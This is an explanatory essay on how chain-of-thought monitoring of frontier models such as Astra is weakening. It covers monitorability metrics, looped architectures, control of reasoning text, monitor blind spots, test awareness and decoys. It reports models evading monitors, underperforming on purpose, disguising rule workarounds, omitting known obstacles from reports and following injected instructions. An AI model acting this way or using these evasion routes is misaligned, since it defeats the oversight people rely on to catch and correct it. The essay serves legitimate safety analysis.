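A safety case depends on its assumptions being true. The safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the internet, but a network fault made that false. If the assumption is written down, the monitoring team at least knows which event should end the run. thezvi was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice. The same company writes the case, reviews it and profits from the model, so an outside reviewer would need to see both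 the case and the monitoring records to check it.

Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought and called this an error, which suggests that it also tries to keep them away from graders. In the autumn it delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. (Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.) Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, so the delay is not evidence that it has a comparable threshold for stopping a run.

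OpenAI has since proposed shared safety standards for all developers. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set level of ability, and the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says that it paused its own training despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced.

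## Why more capable agents can be harder to monitor

OpenAI's proposed standards would base the first safety limit on whether people can still monitor a model, which requires measuring monitorability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties it depends on are weakening.

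Much of the decline concerns the chain of thought. The best-known case for relying on it is Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations. The case amounts to four premises:

1. An agent can't do serious harm without extended reasoning.
2. That reasoning appears in text that people can read.
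3. The text reflects what drives the agent's actions.
4. The monitor understands the text and reports what it finds.

If all four were true, an agent could not cause serious harm without first writing down a plan that a monitor would report. Korbak and colleagues made a weaker claim, separating tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to do so. In the second kind of task, monitoring still catches some misbehaviour, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning.

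Korbak and colleagues also warned that monitorability might not last. With more reinforcement learning, the written reasoning could drift away from ordinary language. Training could also put pressure on the reasoning, and new architectures could let models reason without writing. They urged developers to publish monitorability scores and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author of the paper (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

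### How researchers measure monitorability

For Astra, OpenAI used tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Testers then compare the monitor's answer with the known truth.

| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
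| Intervention | Whether a change made by the testers influenced the answer | The testers add a hint to a question |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The model needs certain theorems for a proof |
| Outcome property | Whether the result has a particular property | The code may cheat its tests |

The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives it as a simple product, which in terms of recall and false positives is

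g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

If a monitor's score is its recall multiplied by its true negative rate, a monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't account for how rare real violations are. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.94, but if only one run in 100,000 were bad, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every bad run.

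Intervention tests need extra care because a monitor has nothing to detect when the hint had no effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model tested with the same public evaluations, describes sampling 30 responses to each question with the hint and 30 without. The testers use some of these responses to select questions where the hint made a difference, and the rest to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions where an ineffective hint seemed to work by chance, and a monitor that correctly found no influence would then be penalised.

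Two results from Guan and colleagues held up when OpenAI tested Astra and Sol. Monitorability generally improves as models write longer chains of thought, and monitors that can read the reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only actions. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which costs money, so a company that handles millions of requests has a reason to prefer the stronger model.

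*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses measures that are easier to apply. A general-purpose language model rates legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the text. These ratings can track a decline in either from one model to the next. But a clear and complete argument could still score well even if the model had reached its answer for some other reason.

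### Harm without much reasoning

Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the most severe risks probably require extended reasoning, especially when an agent has to plan ahead and avoid detection. They left the question open because some dangerous actions need little thought. For example, an agent may need just one command to delete a customer's only backup. Such a command can do more damage as companies give agents access to more important systems.

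More capable models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer without a chain of thought. According to Astra's system card, AISI estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, an older model. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI's tests also found that Astra could do many more tasks without reasoning than earlier models.

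The half-hour horizon for mathematics doesn't translate directly into a safe limit on the length of an attack, because an agent doesn't have to plan a whole attack at once. It may need only enough unwritten reasoning for the next step, with the results of earlier steps serving as its memory. Still, an attack that lasts for days takes far more planning than half an hour of mathematics, and the agent also has to gather information through tool calls, which a monitor can read.

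*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers need to measure which dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. A safety case would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe using only single forward passes, each of which is the computation that produces one token. If Astra's result is even roughly right, evidence about one model can be badly out of date for its successor.

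### Missing and compressed reasoning

The Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, gives some support to the idea that long reasoning has to appear in text. It processes each token through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the model can only send a result from the top layers back to the bottom by writing a token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which works as the model's memory.

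This argument concerns where information has to go. It doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text; models mostly write readable reasoning because they learned from human language. It also doesn't guarantee that everything relevant passes through the text. A model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning in its activations and write out only the harmless part.

At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought were substantially shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, which accounts for most of its lower monitorability. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed, with more unclear phrases. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning might become harder to read later in a long task, when it is most needed for monitoring agents.

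Customers may see even less, because they get summaries instead of the raw text. AISI had planned to monitor its cyber evaluations by reading these summaries, but up to 80% of them were missing when it ran long simulated cyber tasks.

OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't disguise complex reasoning as ordinary, unrelated text. It gave Astra and Sol mathematics problems to solve secretly while they worked on software, choosing problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions always noticed. That monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, though, and a monitor in real use doesn't know what the hidden task is.

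### The dispute over Astra's looped layers

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with "recurrent depth". In such a model, also called a looped Transformer, each token passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes the next one. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found such models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Astra still produces a chain of thought, and the extra computation takes place between one token and the next, although Kahn's description suggests that a looped model writes only its final answer.

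The first reactions to the change were strongly critical. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He said the investigation would have been much weaker without chains of thought (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes both remarks). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

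Pachocki called the reporting confused. He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but attributed this to causes other than architecture. Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* partly supports this position. Reusing layers adds computation before each token, as adding ordinary layers does, so a developer that builds a larger model gets a similar effect.

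Pachocki's answer reassured some critics about Astra, but not about the models that might follow it. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later, whether Astra was unusually good at unwritten reasoning, and whether the design made much deeper models a natural next step. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Research on smaller models gives no clear answer. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, written before the system card appeared, describes one model that was trained with up to 32 loops and run with 64, but the largest looped model in its survey uses only two loops.

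A factor of two may also matter more than it seems to. The same essay cites experiments on open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that a model could do without a chain of thought. If *d* is the factor by which depth increases, the task length grows by

2^(log *d* / log 1.3)

With *d* = 2, that is about six times. According to the essay, the figure of 1.3 is fairly uncertain and extra loops will probably help less than extra layers, so the result is closer to an upper estimate. Geoffrey Irving of AISI makes a related objection. Experts in the theory of computation told him that a depth limit has to be very low before it restricts much.

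Another objection is that limiting the reasoning for each token may not limit the reasoning in a whole run. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped designs in which the first pass over a new token can read the results of the last pass over earlier ones. Reasoning could then continue from token to token even if the written words were filler, and the argument that long reasoning must pass through text would fail. This applies only to some looped designs, and the post doesn't establish that Astra uses one. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing. Redwood has asked companies to disclose such information.

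OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) partly supports both sides. It found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model gets better at predicting text, so ordinary progress makes models harder to monitor. But some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning. OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it was quite confident architecture was not to blame, but it was referring to Astra's control over its chain of thought, not its ability to reason without one. Avoiding looped layers would remove only one possible cause of the decline in monitorability.

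### Text that leaves out the real cause

A chain of thought can be long and readable and still omit what determined the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the opinion. This happened even when Astra reasoned at length. But its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor could learn more from the answer and less from the reasoning.

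Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models expose a harmful plan when they have to work it out in writing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) qualifies this by reporting that monitors can fail to identify the key factors behind an answer even when the model could not have reached it without its chain of thought. The two findings are compatible because a model may have to write out a long calculation but not its reason for preferring one starting assumption to another.

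Models may also shape their reasoning text on request. OpenAI measures this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that Yueh-Han and colleagues described in 2026. Each task combines a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Long chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. Among those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, models followed the instruction at these rates:

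| Model | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI also found a large increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, though control again weakened over longer reasoning. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The question was about an official's nickname and needed little or no reasoning, so the example doesn't show that Astra could do the same with a hard problem.

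Astra's control increased more during reinforcement learning than OpenAI had seen in earlier models. OpenAI was fairly confident that graders had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. According to OpenAI's November study, training on data generated by other models can also increase control. Developers would find such data hard to give up because they use it widely.

Models with more control over their text do not necessarily conceal more. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's November tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. CoT-Control is therefore best treated as an early warning, because it measures an ability that a misaligned model could use, not whether the model would use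 it.

### Monitors with the agent's blind spots

A monitor can misjudge a violation even when the agent describes it honestly. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workarounds as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more openly described the same kind of step as a way around the rules. The monitor, itself a version of Sol, missed more of Astra's workarounds. OpenAI says Astra's wording is consistent with motivated reasoning, in which a model convinces itself that an action it is inclined to take is acceptable, but doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

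A monitor trained similarly to an agent may accept the same bad excuses for risky actions. This overlap could begin during the agent's training, if other models supervise it. OpenAI said that Astra was its first model whose training other models had supervised in a significant way, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. If those supervisors accept a bad excuse, they may teach it to the new model, and a monitor from the same family would then be unlikely to flag it.

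A monitor might also recognise a violation and not report it, a risk that worried OpenAI's critics in March. The main incidents since then provide little evidence about this risk, because no chain-of-thought monitor was reading the July evaluation and the monitor in September did report the problem. A developer could test for the risk by giving a monitor known violations by copies of itself and by unrelated models, then comparing recall. Lower recall on its own copies would be a warning, but it wouldn't show whether the monitor had misunderstood the violations or chosen not to report them. A monitor that recognised the test cases as planted could also report all of them and still not report a real violation.

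### What fell and what improved in Astra

Astra's monitorability fell even when OpenAI gave it no instructions about monitors. The table compares it with Sol at similar lengths of text.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a narrower gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Consistently higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

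The better score for actions is partly a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often mention what influenced them, and partly a result of the monitor's errors about Sol. OpenAI's production monitors read everything, so the last row is the most relevant to them.

Astra could sometimes evade a monitor when OpenAI told it about the monitor or instructed it to avoid detection. This was easiest when Astra underperformed on purpose and hardest when a task needed long reasoning or left incriminating actions.

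Astra did better than Sol on most tests of alignment and robustness. In simulated workplaces without a policy on when to ask for approval, the share of tasks with a misaligned outcome fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. When agents came across a message board with instructions to do things such as disclose private information, Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Gray Swan, a company that tests models' resistance to attack, estimated that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts in 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. OpenAI cited the alignment results as its reason for releasing Astra despite the decline in monitorability.

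If a newer model commits fewer violations but is harder to monitor, the number of flags can fall even as more violations go undetected. Suppose an older model commits 1,000 violations and the monitor catches 90% of them, which produces 900 flags and leaves 100 undetected. If a newer model commits 500 and the monitor catches 70%, there are only 350 flags, but 150 violations go undetected. OpenAI reported 53% fewer serious flags for Astra in coding work, but some of that drop could reflect missed violations because the monitor relied on the chain of thought to identify misalignment. The workplace results are stronger evidence because testers don't need to interpret an agent's reasoning to check whether it made a purchase or sent out data.

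According to OpenAI's November system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors that also see actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

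### OpenAI's promise of a limit

In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". Alignment generalises if a model also behaves well in situations its training did not cover. Gizmodo noted at the time that OpenAI had not explained how it would define the limit. OpenAI could also go past the limit without breaking its promise if it found other convincing evidence that a model was aligned.

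GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to monitor by the chain-of-thought score but easier to monitor by the score for actions, so the effect of any limit would depend on which score it used. An enforceable limit would also have to specify the tests, the monitor, the length of reasoning and who decides when a model has failed. OpenAI released Astra although it evaded monitors better in some tests. The company may have judged that the model was still within the limit, but outsiders can't check this without a published threshold.

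Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Tomek Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI since leading the 2025 paper, said that this monitoring had "no good substitute now". His colleague Micah Carroll argued that all developers had an interest in agreeing on shared bounds, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A company that kept its limit alone could lose customers to a cheaper model that writes less, so a shared agreement seems more likely to last than one developer's promise.

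### Agents that recognise a test

Developers estimate a monitor's recall and a model's conduct mostly from tests, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra showed this awareness and that Apollo had only three days for testing.

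OpenAI tries to make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. For its replay of past coding tasks, it had a model guess which of two versions was the original. The model picked the simulated version as the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The simulation was fairly realistic, at least to that model. A model in the middle of a task has different clues and may be better or worse at recognising a simulation.

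Developers can also exclude runs in which a model mentions a test, but this works only if the model writes down its suspicions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. In 1,000 test runs, it states its suspicion in 500, suspects a test without saying so in 250 and suspects nothing in 250. It misbehaves ten times, which is 1% of all runs. Excluding the 500 runs with a stated suspicion raises the estimate to 2%, half the true rate of 4%. As models write down less of their reasoning, they may leave more of their suspicions unstated.

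OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model appears to act on its thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the test result. Astra did this more than Sol in some tests and less in others. Another model identifies these cases by interpreting the chain of thought, which can't prove that those thoughts caused the behaviour.

A model could also try to manipulate a monitorability test. On impossible coding tasks, Astra became less monitorable when OpenAI told it to, but it seemed unable to become more monitorable, so for now a good score on that test probably isn't faked. If a model could write more candidly during tests than in real use, its score would not show how monitorable it is once deployed.

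### Other safeguards and what they leave open

The most direct way to address a shared blind spot is to use different kinds of monitors. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations, 20 of which rely on an excuse that the developer's own models tend to accept. A monitor from the same model family catches 95% of the other 80 but only 10% of these 20, for a total of 78. Adding a second copy raises the total to about 82 at best, because it accepts the same excuse. If the developer instead adds a weaker monitor from another company that catches 60% of both kinds of violation, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, the total rises to about 91. However, companies may be reluctant to give a competitor's model access to their agents' private reasoning, and models from different developers may still share faults if they learned from similar data.

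Activation classifiers could help where the chain of thought is empty, and OpenAI is studying them as an alternative to reading the reasoning. But if a developer found the training examples by reading chains of thought, the classifiers may learn little about misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the text. Pachocki also told reporters that OpenAI might find ways to make models write more. Longer reasoning would cost more and give monitors more to read, but it would help only if the extra text reflected what the model was doing.

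Tripwires, such as the decoys that OpenAI plans to use, don't depend on reasoning. A fake password that no legitimate task requires would cause few false alarms, but it can't detect an agent that never encounters it. Agents may also recognise decoys. In OpenAI's test with a planted flag, Sol's reasoning included speculation about how the testers had built the trap. If an agent leaves a decoy untouched, the developer can't tell whether the agent respected the boundary or recognised it as a decoy.

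Containment limits what an agent can do between checks, which can be far apart. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's reviewer model checks reinforcement learning runs and internal coding work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, and the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. But the September breach showed that a network can have holes its owner doesn't know about. A sandbox also can't help if an agent deliberately does poor safety research, because people will take the results out of the sandbox themselves.
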